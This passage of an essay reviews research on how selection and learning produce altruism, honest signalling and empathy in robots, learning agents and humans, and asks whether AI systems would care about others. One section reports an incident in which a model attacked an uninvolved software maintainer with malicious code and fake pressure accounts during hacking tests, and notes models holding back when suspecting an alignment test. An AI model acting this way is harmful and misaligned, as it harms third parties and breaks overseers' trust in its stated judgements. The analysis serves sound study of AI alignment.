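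Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots still shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but individual populations drifted to very different levels of sharing. Hamilton's rule predicts this too, because selection then acts neither for nor against sharing.

Theorists usually derive the rule by assuming that each mutation has a small effect. In these robots, about 40% of mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, but the rule held. The test was less demanding in another respect, because a shared item was worth the same whatever the other robots did, whereas two animals that help each other may achieve more than twice as much as one alone.

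The robots had no memory, could not recognize kin, and sensed only nearby objects and the colour of the walls, yet in closely related groups they gave away most of their rewards. Selection can therefore produce self-sacrifice in an agent that has no model of other minds and no concern for anyone.

### Honest and deceptive signals

Agents can also help others by giving them information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. Robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly reduce a robot's fitness, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that signalled its location might lose its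 place.

The experimenters varied whether colonies consisted of clones or unrelated robots, and whether the parents of the next generation were the best 20% of robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. For comparison, they evolved colonies whose blue lights did not work.

| Colony members | Who became parents | What the blue light came to signal | Effect of working lights on food gathering |
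|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Robots in the best colonies | Food in 12 populations, poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | The best robots | Food or poison, with poison signals less frequent | Better |
| Strangers | Robots in the best colonies | Food or poison, with poison signals less frequent | Better |
| Strangers | The best robots | Nothing useful: robots lit up far from the food | Worse |

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the deception became possible because blue light at first accidentally indicated where food was. Early robots flashed at random, and because robots gathered around the food, there was more blue light there. Robots that approached blue light therefore ate more, and attraction to it spread. A robot could then draw competitors away from the food by lighting up somewhere else. At the end of the experiment, robots in 17 of the 20 populations were still attracted to blue light,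 although the attraction had been weakening for 200 generations. These colonies gathered less food than colonies that could not signal.

Building colonies from clones or selecting whole colonies was enough to stop robots misleading each other. Among clones, a misled robot carries the same genes as the one that misled it. When whole colonies are selected, every robot in a winning colony has the same chance of becoming a parent, so a robot gains nothing by eating more than its neighbours. But selecting colonies of unrelated robots was inefficient. With the lights disabled, these colonies gathered less food than any other colonies, probably because a robot that foraged well in a poor colony left no descendants.

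*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) later found that how often robots signalled was a poor guide to whether their signals were reliable. Anyone checking the reliability of such a system would have to compare the signals with the food's location.

The honest robots also had nobody outside the colony to mislead. Copies of one AI system are more like clones than strangers, so selection could make them honest with one another without making them honest with the people who supervise them.

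### What if everyone did this?

Hamilton's rule concerns behaviour. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull instead study how selection shapes preferences when agents choose their own actions but their payoffs determine how many successors they have. They consider a large population in which agents meet in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences.

Their result depends on a number they call the index of assortativity, σ. For a rare new preference, σ is the probability that an agent who has it will meet another agent who has it. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1/2 if a preference passes from parents to children and siblings interact. Selection favours agents who behave as if they maximize

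u(x, y) = (1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x)

where x is the agent's own action, y is its partner's, and π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would earn if its partner acted as it does, so the agent puts weight σ on the question "what if everyone did this?"

The proof rests on a simple observation. Suppose everyone plays y and a rare mutant plays z. The mutant meets an ordinary agent with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so on average it earns

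(1 − σ) · π(z, y) + σ · π(z, z)

This is the same formula. The ordinary agents have already picked the action that maximises it, so a mutant that acts differently earns less. The result depends on some technical conditions, including that the agents have a single best response to their own behaviour. It may also fail if agents can see each other's preferences, because a reputation for being stubborn or vengeful can then be an advantage.

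Alger and Weibull illustrate the result with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. If both cooperate, each earns 5. If both defect, each earns 3. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 2. Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates. Against a partner who always defects, it earns 3 − x. If both players cooperate with probability x, each earns 3 + 3x − x². The agent's utility when everyone else defects is therefore

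(1 − σ)(3 − x) + σ(3 + 3x − x²) = 3 + (4σ − 1)x − σx²

Some cooperation raises this only if σ is above 1/4. Beyond that point, the stable probability of cooperating is (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), until it reaches 1 at σ = 2/3.

| Assortativity σ | Stable probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0% |
| 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.67 or more | 100% |

At σ = 0.5, the ordinary agents cooperate two-thirds of the time and earn 4.56 on average. A rare mutant that always defects earns 4.33, and one that always cooperates earns 4.50, so neither spreads. If meetings were random, the defector would earn 5.67 against the same population and would take over.

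This is a kind of morality, but it is not concern for the partner. Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two people each choose left or right. If they choose the same, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose left gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everyone chooses left. A visitor who cares only about what would happen if everyone did the same will choose at random, which gives the local partner 1 on average. A selfish visitor will choose right to earn 1, and the partner gets 2. The moral visitor helps the partner less than the selfish one does because the moral visitor's choice doesn't depend on what the partner is actually doing.

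The theory also predicts that agents will treat outsiders worse once they can recognize them. Suppose a new moral outlook appears in one group, 40 of its 100 members adopt it, and everyone finds half of their partners within their own group. If agents cannot tell who belongs to which group, σ is about 0.2, and selection favours giving morality a weight of about 0.2 with every partner. If they can tell, the stable weight is about 0.39 within the group and zero outside it. By the same reasoning, one person could be moral with relatives and quite selfish in a market.

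### Evolving a reward for other agents' success

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested whether evolution would make learning agents value one another's success. In each game, five agents drawn from a population of 50 moved around a grid for 1,000 steps and earned 1 point for every apple they collected.

In the Cleanup game, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. The apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. A player has to leave the field to clean the water, and cleaning earns nothing. The game starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so all the players score zero if nobody cleans.

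In the Harvest game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all in a patch that has been picked clean. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the apples stop growing back for good. In both games, a player can also fine another player. The player who imposes the fine loses 1 point, and the player who is fined loses 50.

Each agent had two parts. A policy network chose its actions and learned by reinforcement. A small reward network supplied an extra, internal reward, so the agent learned from

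total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

Evolution adjusted the reward network's weights over a period much longer than a game, and the weights stayed fixed during play. The policies always competed on individual scores, but Wang and colleagues tried two ways of selecting the reward networks. In one, each agent had its own reward network, and evolution selected the two together on that agent's score. In the other, all five players in a game shared one reward network drawn from a separate population, and its fitness was the group's total score.

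| Reward networks | Choice of partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No improvement |
| One per agent, selected on the agent's score | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on the agent's score | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high scores in both |
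| Shared, selected on the group's score | Random | Very high scores in both |

With random partners, a reward network that made its owner clean the water helped all five players equally, but only the owner lost time. Selection on individual scores therefore did not favour it, as Hamilton's rule predicts when relatedness (r) is close to zero. Matching cooperators with one another raised r, but this worked only if the agents also had a reward network that could turn other players' success into a reward they could learn from.

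The shared network combined both of the conditions that kept Floreano's robots honest: its five users had identical copies, and it was selected on the group's total score. The experiment therefore does not show how much each condition contributed. The two are hard to separate because the score of a network with five users is naturally the sum of their scores. The policies still competed on individual scores, but they cooperated because their reward functions were selected on the group's total.

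Wang and colleagues also examined the best shared networks. The Cleanup networks were simple and made seeing other players earn points rewarding in itself. The Harvest networks had developed two large weights with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference, in which other players' success is good but overpicking is not. An unlimited drive to see others do well would have been a poor guide in Harvest, because players earn points by picking apples and too much picking can destroy the orchard.

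These drives come closer to concern than anything in the robot experiments, because the agents learned from other agents' gains directly. But the experimenters gave each reward network an exact record of every player's points, so the network didn't need to infer from behaviour how another agent was doing. A version that used the points other players expected to earn, and so depended on the agents' own estimates, did worse and was less stable. In these games, points were also all there was to a player's welfare. The designers had specified who the other players were and what was good for them, and only the weight given to those players was left to evolve.

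### Writing relatedness into the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, left out the evolution and wrote the weighting into the reward themselves. Each agent has a string of "genes", and its reward is

own payoff + Σ h · (other agent's payoff)

where h is the share of genes the two agents have in common. An agent with genes 1111 gives a weight of 3/4 to the payoff of an agent with genes 1110. If cooperating costs the agent 1 and brings its partner 3, it changes the agent's total reward by 3h − 1. The agent should therefore cooperate with partners that share more than a third of its genes.

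In one experiment, 64 agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes, played prisoner's dilemmas with each other. They could recognize individual opponents but could not see anyone's genes. They learned to cooperate with close relatives and defect against distant ones, and how close a relative had to be depended on the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the shared payoffs, they all learned to defect. In another experiment, the agents could not recognize anyone but mostly met agents with the same genes, and they too cooperated more than agents with purely individual rewards.

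The match with Hamilton's rule is partly built in, because the reward contains the rule's terms. The experiments show that ordinary learners can find the behaviour that this reward favours, but not that evolution would produce the reward.

The scheme leads to social patterns that fixed teams cannot have. Suppose agent A shares 60% of its genes with B and 60% with C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. When resources are scarce, A may be on good terms with both while B and C fight each other. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that A might then mediate, or join one of them to eliminate the other. They also expect an agent to be indifferent to any agent with which it shares no genes.

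### Beings that cannot repay

Selection can also favour helping between unrelated agents, but only while the helper gains more by helping than by acting alone. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe robots that could earn points by pushing tokens to a wall. When every token was too heavy for one robot, all 20 populations evolved to push together. When the arena also contained light tokens that earned points only for the robot pushing them, groups of unrelated robots stopped moving the heavy ones.

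When the benefit of helping comes later, this is called reciprocal altruism. Suppose two animals each earn 11 if both help and 5 if neither does, while one that refuses a helpful partner earns 20 and leaves the partner with nothing. In a single meeting, refusing earns more than helping. But if the partner helps at first and then copies the other's last move, an animal that always refuses earns 20 once and 5 from then on. Always refusing then earns more than always helping only if the chance of each further meeting is below 60%.

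Reciprocity requires animals to meet repeatedly and recognize one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports few clear examples outside humans. Vampire bats are probably one, since they share blood with hungry companions and are more likely to feed those that recently fed them. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* simulated robots without memory. Those with unrelated partners evolved to help less often than they would have by accident, while those paired with clones helped a great deal.

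Unlike kinship, reciprocity can favour helping a member of another species. Some large reef fish let small cleaner fish remove parasites from their mouths. When a predator attacks, the large fish may wait for the cleaner to leave before fleeing, although it could swallow the cleaner and go at once. It returns to the same cleaner many times, so waiting protects a service it will need again.

A field mouse in the path of a harvesting robot has no service to offer it. The mouse shares no genes with the robot, so r is zero, and under Hamilton's rule selection does not favour any help that reduces the robot's fitness, even if it saves the mouse's life. The mouse cannot fine the robot, as the players in Wang and colleagues' games could, and if the robot kills it, it cannot refuse to cooperate later.

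Asking "what if everyone did this?" does not protect the mouse either. Alger and Weibull apply their formula to a rich person and a poor person who were equally likely to end up rich. A rich agent that puts enough weight on morality gives away some of its wealth, because a rule of giving would have helped it if it had been poor. The robot could never have been in the mouse's place, so its lineage gains nothing from such a rule.

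None of this favours cruelty. If sparing the mouse does not reduce the agent's fitness, both sides of Hamilton's rule are zero and selection favours neither choice, as happened among Waibel's robots when r equalled c/b. Chance then determines which lineages spare mice. If sparing them uses fuel or time, selection works against it.

Concern for such beings can still arise as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that psychological altruism can evolve if it spreads the genes behind it better than the alternatives do, often in a form directed at relatives or at partners who reciprocate. But a drive to help relatives relies on cues to kinship, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose feeding a chick lowers a bird's own reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the chick's by 3, and 5% of the chicks in nests are cuckoos. The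 average relatedness is 0.95 × 1/2, or 0.475, so the benefit counts for 1.43 units. This is more than the 1 unit lost, so selection keeps the habit of feeding every chick in the nest, including the cuckoos. If 40% of the chicks were cuckoos, the benefit would count for only 0.9 units and selection would remove the habit.

A bird that could recognize cuckoos without any loss to itself would do better at any percentage. Care that reaches outsiders by mistake is therefore most likely to last where telling them apart is difficult or uses a lot of resources. An agent that perceives and reasons well can tell them apart easily, and continued selection for its own success would tend to narrow its care. Humans are an uncertain counterexample. They distinguish easily between species and still feed stray cats, but selection has had little time to act on the habit under modern conditions, and feeding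 a stray cat barely reduces the number of children they have.

In breeder selection, people choose the selection criterion, so they can make it include the success of a creature that is no use to the agent. Wang and colleagues' reward networks came to value other players' points because those points counted towards the group's total, whether or not the players were useful. The designers could have added a sixth creature that collected apples but never cleaned, fined or helped anyone, and included its apples in the total. If the reward networks had received its points as input, selection should have favoured valuing them. Wang and colleagues did not try this. Their five players could all affect one another's scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the evolved drive would extend to a creature outside the total.

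## Why understanding another mind is different from caring about it

Outside games like those of Wang and colleagues, an agent has no record of how others are doing. It has to infer their welfare from what it can observe, which requires a model of other minds. Swindlers are evidence that even a good model doesn't bring concern with it, since they understand their victims and harm them anyway. But they might be exceptions to a link that usually holds, because someone who fully grasped what an injury feels like might hesitate to inflict one.

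Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another being feels, from affective empathy, which is having one's own state changed by those feelings. Concern goes further than either because it includes wanting to help. A train passenger upset by a crying child can comfort the child, but can also relieve their own distress by moving to another carriage, which doesn't help the child.

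### Predicting people by imitating them

Yudkowsky's essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) argues that a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out its behaviour purely by observation, the way one might work out a car's. But people can predict each other by making their own, similar brains behave as the other person's would. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy", and it is one way of achieving cognitive empathy. He uses "sympathy" to mean smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when someone else hurts, which is affective empathy.

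Selection pressure favoured sympathy, first toward relatives and then toward allies who return favours. Evolution could have produced a separate urge for each kind of help, like the one that makes vampire bats feed hungry companions. But a creature that winces whenever its friends wince will help them in far more situations, without needing a definition of what they want. Yudkowsky argues that the machinery for imitating other minds already existed, so sympathy required little further change. People can also stop feeling sympathy, as they often do toward enemies in war.

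A program could predict people without any of this by running a separate model of a person, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and keeping the results apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would see people as "just machines with pressable buttons". While it still needed their cooperation, it would study what pleased and angered them, and it might display a smile when that was useful.

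Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evolutionary part of this account is a guess, but the conclusion about AI doesn't depend on it. Under a selection criterion that scores predictions, a program that suffers along with people gets the same score as one that only calculates what they will do, if both predict equally well. Selecting for understanding would therefore produce sympathy only if the easiest way to predict people involved sympathy. Even predicting people by imitating them doesn't guarantee sympathy, since a chess player can accurately imagine an opponent's dismay at a surprise move and enjoy it.

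### Seeing a need and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built simulated agents that could have either kind of empathy without the other. Their simplest world is modeled on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys, separated by a mesh, shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, while the other, the Partner, can do nothing.

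Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays there until the agent eats. On each step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

The Possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is any reduction in a number D, its drive, which measures how far its body is from the state it should be in. D is 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

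D = D(Possessor) + w · D(Partner), with w = 0.5

| Condition | Possessor observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive added to Possessor's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, short episodes |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food, short episodes |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, long episodes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner needed it, long episodes |

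Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it stays High, and its own drive is 0.05. If it passes the food, it has a 10% risk of becoming Low, so its expected drive is 0.35. An agent that counts only its own drive should eat, even if it can observe the Partner's energy, because that energy doesn't enter the calculation. If the agent also counts the Partner's drive, the total is 1.55 when it eats, but the expected total is only about 0.37 when it passes.

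The Possessor earned reward only when its drive fell, and lasting longer earned it nothing in itself. So although the Partner's collapse also ended the episode for the Possessor, this gave it no direct selfish reason to help.

Helping took more work in two other worlds. In the first, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the second, both agents roamed a field, and about once every 2,000 steps each had an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. A healthy companion was useful in this world because either agent might need rescuing next. Agents that only observed each other's energy still did not learn to help, but agents with coupled drives did.

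These results follow almost directly from the reward. Yoshida and Man added the coupling by hand and fixed its weight, and an agent that learns to reduce a total will reduce whichever parts are easy to reduce. An earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), calls the coupling term hypothetical, and neither version explains how such a term might arise. The experiments are more useful for showing what each component does. Knowledge of the Partner's need had no effect on its own, but it made a coupled agent's help better targeted.

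It is also unclear whether the coupled Possessor had anything like concern. It could lower the added part of its drive only by feeding the Partner. If it could also have shut out the signal, as the train passenger does by changing carriages, it might have learned to do that instead.

### Reading another body

In the earlier experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then removed this access. Each agent now displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its energy. The Possessor could see its own expression and sense its own energy, so it could train a second network, a decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the estimate in place of the true value.

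In the row of squares, energy was continuous and fell by 0.003 per step. An episode ended when either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. The table gives the average episode length in steps, with 95% confidence intervals, for Possessors that also saw the Partner's raw expression in the cognitive and full conditions.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
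| Affective empathy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full empathy | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A Partner that started at zero and never ate would last 333 steps, so the Possessor with only cognitive empathy probably fed it almost nothing. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but the benefit is less certain in the affective condition, where the intervals overlap.

Agents with an untrained decoder did surprisingly well, given that its estimates were arbitrary. This did not happen in the simpler food-sharing world. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation, but suspect it has to do with energy being continuous. Even an arbitrary decoder's output changes as the Partner's energy changes, so reducing that output may sometimes have happened to require feeding the Partner.

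The decoder works only if both bodies express the same state in the same way. Yoshida and Man gave the two agents identical expression networks, a reasonable simplification for members of one species. Suppose that a Partner with an energy of −0.8 looked the way the Possessor does when its own energy is 0. The Partner's true drive, which in this world is the square of its energy, would be 0.64, but the Possessor would estimate it at 0. The Partner would starve even though the coupling worked perfectly. People make a similar mistake when they take a frightened chimpanzee's bared teeth for a smile. An AI system that has never been hungry or in pain would have no such states of its own to learn the decoding from.

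### When people know but do not feel

Clinical research suggests that even among humans, whose brains and bodies are very much alike, a person can understand what others feel without feeling for them, or feel for them without understanding. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Based on teachers' ratings, they assigned 21 to a group with psychopathic tendencies, meaning antisocial behaviour combined with callous and unemotional traits, and 23 to a group with conduct problems alone. Another 21 had an autism spectrum diagnosis, and 31 served as a comparison group.

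Two tasks measured whether the boys could follow what others were thinking. In one, a boy hides chocolate from a girl without realizing she is watching through a window, and the participant has to say where the boy thinks she will look. In the other, participants described cartoons in which triangles appear to trick each other. To measure feelings, Jones and colleagues asked the boys how much they would care about the victim in stories that cast them as the aggressor, and how much fear or guilt they would feel in various situations.

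| Group | Following others' thoughts | Own fear and care for victims |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | No clear difference from comparison boys | Lower |
| Autism | Lower | In line with comparison boys |
| Conduct problems only | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The low concern among the boys with psychopathic tendencies partly reflects how the group was chosen, since teachers had already rated them as callous. Their ability to follow other people's thoughts is more informative. They did this about as well as the comparison boys, although groups this small could hide a modest difference. The boys with conduct problems show that behaving badly does not by itself imply a lack of feeling for victims. Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, found a similar split in a community sample of 110 people, linking psychopathic traits to weaker sharing of others'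 emotions and autistic traits to difficulty taking their perspective.

People with psychopathy may have gaps in cognitive empathy as well as reduced affective empathy, particularly in recognizing the emotions that matter most for concern. The psychologist James Blair has proposed that affective empathy depends on recognizing signs of distress. A child who hurts a playmate usually finds the playmate's fear unpleasant and learns not to cause it. According to the review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, researchers think people with psychopathy have trouble recognizing fear and sadness in others, and that this interferes with such learning.

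Brain scans raise the question of whether people with psychopathy lack the emotional response or just don't use it. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people videos of hands interacting, sometimes painfully, and also put them through similar interactions. When participants simply watched, brain regions that respond to a person's own experiences were less active in the offenders. The difference shrank markedly when the experimenters told participants to feel with the people in the videos. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* concludes that adults with psychopathy can take in what another person feels but don't do so without instruction, though it calls this reading of brain activity somewhat speculative.

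In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners pictures of bodily harm and obtained a less hopeful result. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* reports that when the prisoners imagined the harm happening to someone else, the amygdala and insula, two brain regions involved in emotion and pain, responded less in those with stronger psychopathic traits. The two experiments gave different instructions, and imagining another person's pain may not be the same as trying to feel it. In both, though, understanding that someone was in pain did not reliably produce the usual response.

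Instructions may also matter in autism. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brain responses to others' experiences can be close to normal when the task explicitly encourages them to share those experiences. The sharp contrast between the two conditions may therefore partly reflect what experimenters asked people to do.

### Answering correctly and attacking anyway

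A language model can also judge an action correctly without acting on that judgement. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with access to the real internet. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs affected real people or organizations.

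AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, although it often said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it attacked in every run they observed, even when they added 16 pieces of information about the target and the setting. Explicitly telling it not to attack had much more effect, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, most of them to a lesser degree.

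The knowledge the model showed under questioning may have played no part in its decisions, so we can't conclude that it knew and didn't care. While working on the task, it often asserted on poor grounds that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its reasoning was biased toward conclusions that would let it finish the task. They also found many attacks, by several models, in which the written reasoning never mentioned possible harm. Their evidence comes from hacking exercises and relies heavily on the models' own statements, so the cause remains uncertain. But whether the model ignored its judgement or never consulted it, someone who had only asked it about the attack would have wrongly expected it to hold back.

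### Whether learned rewards spill over to others

Understanding can exist without concern, but concern might still arise by default in the kinds of learner that people build. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that empathy arose this way in mammals. A brain receives rewards or punishments, such as food or pain, in only a few of the situations it needs to evaluate, so it learns a reward model that predicts the reward from its internal description of a situation. Separate concepts for "my injury" and "her injury" would be wasteful, so an efficient description represents the two in much the same way. A reward model that has learned to rate my injuries as bad will then rate hers as bad too.

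In a small example, the description has three features: whether there is an injury, whether it concerns the agent itself, and whether it concerns someone else. The reward model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present. The reward is −10 for the agent's own injury and 0 for everything else.

| Situation | Actual reward | Prediction after own experience only | Prediction after seeing others too | Same, with an extra feature for "injury to me" |
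|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own injury | −10 | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Own comfort | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Other's injury | 0 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Other's comfort | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

An agent that has learned only from its own experience assigns the full −10 to "injury", so it expects a stranger's injury to be as bad as its own. Millidge describes this spillover.

Byrnes objected in the comments that the spillover should not last. If watching someone eat chocolate makes the brain predict a reward, the error when no chocolate arrives corrects the reward model. In the example, the agent would also learn that other people's injuries bring it no reward. With three features it can't fit all four cases, and the best compromise still rates a stranger's injury 5 points below a stranger's comfort. Adding a feature for "injury to me" lets it fit all four exactly, and a stranger's injury then has no effect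 on its rating.

In this example, the spillover persists only in a learner too simple to tell the cases apart. Byrnes argues that telling oneself from others is easy, and compares it to distinguishing tofu from feta, which look alike but are easy to tell apart after one bite. Millidge grants that larger models might draw finer distinctions, although they might also generalize more broadly.

Millidge replied that people do lose much of their empathy with age and repeated exposure. Where empathy persists, Millidge thinks the brain treats the spillover as a raw signal and turns it into an actual reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes prefers the idea that the brain detects when a thought imitates someone else and withholds the correction. Both explanations add something to ordinary reward learning, so they disagree mainly about whether ordinary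 reward learning produces the raw signal by itself. Byrnes has since accepted that some gut reactions can escape correction, as phobias do, because expecting to feel disgust can itself cause disgust, but still thinks the brain's main system for motivation keeps correcting itself.

The evidence leans toward Byrnes. Lamm, Bukowski and Silani (2016), in *From shared to distinct self–other representations in empathy*, treat the ability to tell one's own feelings from another's as one of empathy's two basic components, alongside shared representations. Adults who wince at a stranger's injury know whose injury it is, so something other than confusion must sustain the response. Yoshida and Man's agents with cognitive empathy had a learned estimate of future reward and could see the Partner's energy, but the estimate did not spill over to the Partner and lead them to help. This is only weak evidence,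 because the agents received their own energy and the Partner's as separate inputs and had no need to represent the two alike. Millidge cites rats that will not pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock, but an evolved mechanism would explain this equally well.

Spillover could also lead to competition or avoidance instead of concern. One commenter pointed out that an agent that absorbs a friend's liking for chocolate will probably want to eat the chocolate itself, and so compete with the friend for it. Another admitted that seeing how hamburger meat is made would spoil the burger, and that people who like burgers tend not to think about it. Affective empathy therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking about suffering as well as a reason to help. Millidge claims only that spillover might give designers something to strengthen, not that it would make an AI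 safe, and designers would still have to learn how to strengthen it.

### Whether human kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that human empathy began as a side effect of how brains work, but they draw the opposite conclusion about AI. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that early humans predicted one another by pretending to be one another, and that this pretence affected their own feelings. Predicting others this way was easy because they all had the same kind of brain. Gradient descent does not start with a humanlike brain, so an AI has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself. It can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes and feels no pain.

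Yudkowsky and Soares also think that kindness needed particular conditions to spread beyond family and allies. Human ancestors lived in small groups and could not calculate exactly how closely related they were to each member, so friendship and family love blurred into a general goodwill. Birds that feed cuckoo chicks similarly extend care beyond their own kin. Aliens that were better at mathematics before they became social might feel kinship in exact proportion to shared descent and nothing for anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to cultural accidents, such as Christian universalism's role in ending slavery. A shorter companion piece, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that an AI that started out somewhat kind might not stay that way as it grew smarter and changed.

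A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay from the same debate, was unconvinced by a similar list of about ten causes of human kindness. The commenter thought the argument depended on assuming from the start that kindness is very unusual. The length of such a list doesn't show how rare kindness is. If kindness needed all ten causes, and each independently had an even chance of occurring, it would arise in about one in 1,000 histories. If any one of the ten were enough, it would fail to arise in only about one in 1,000. We can't tell from human history alone which of these is closer to the truth.

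Another reply applies to language models in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a model starts without anything like a human brain, but it then spends most of its training predicting what people have written. By the time developers train it to act as an assistant, its concepts of pain, pity and fairness are already human ones, and it has little else from which to form a concept of itself. Millidge hopes this would make an AI's representations of people and of itself similar enough for rewards to generalize from one to the other, but also lists the difference in bodies as a reason for doubt.

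Human writing contains a great deal of concern for others, but it also contains the thoughts of torturers and swindlers, and a model has to predict all of it. This gives the model broad cognitive empathy but doesn't determine whose attitudes it will act on. AISI ran eight models, all trained on human text, through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party ranged from zero for two models to 60% for Mythos 5. The text they had in common can't explain these differences, which probably come mostly from ability and later training.

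When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Five of the other models mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, so some human concern may have survived their training. However, the newer Anthropic models among those five were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test, and a model that suspects this may hold back without caring about the victim.

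## Whether an agent with no model of other minds would avoid harming them

A language model learns about people from what they have written, but an agent that evolves from random weights in a simulated world may have no idea that other minds exist. Such an agent could not resent a rival or enjoy a victim's fear, but it could still harm others without malice, as a combine harvester kills mice.

Having no model of other minds can mean several things. An agent may start without one and learn it later, as people perhaps do. Psychologists test children for such a model with false-belief tests, which ask where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they weren't watching. Children start to pass at about four. But as Robalino and Robson note in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016), an experiment that measured how long infants looked at a scene found signs of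 the ability at 15 months, so some of it may be innate. Other agents may never learn a model. An agent may also learn one but give it no weight. It can then predict exactly what will hurt an animal, but it rates an outcome the same whether or not the animal gets hurt.

### The argument that a model is necessary

The case against relying on an agent without a model has three premises:

1. An agent reliably avoids an outcome only if its evaluation responds to that outcome or to something correlated with it.
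2. An agent with no model of other minds cannot evaluate harm to a sentient being as such. It can respond only to correlates, such as a cry or a bite.
3. Correlates come apart from harm when circumstances change.

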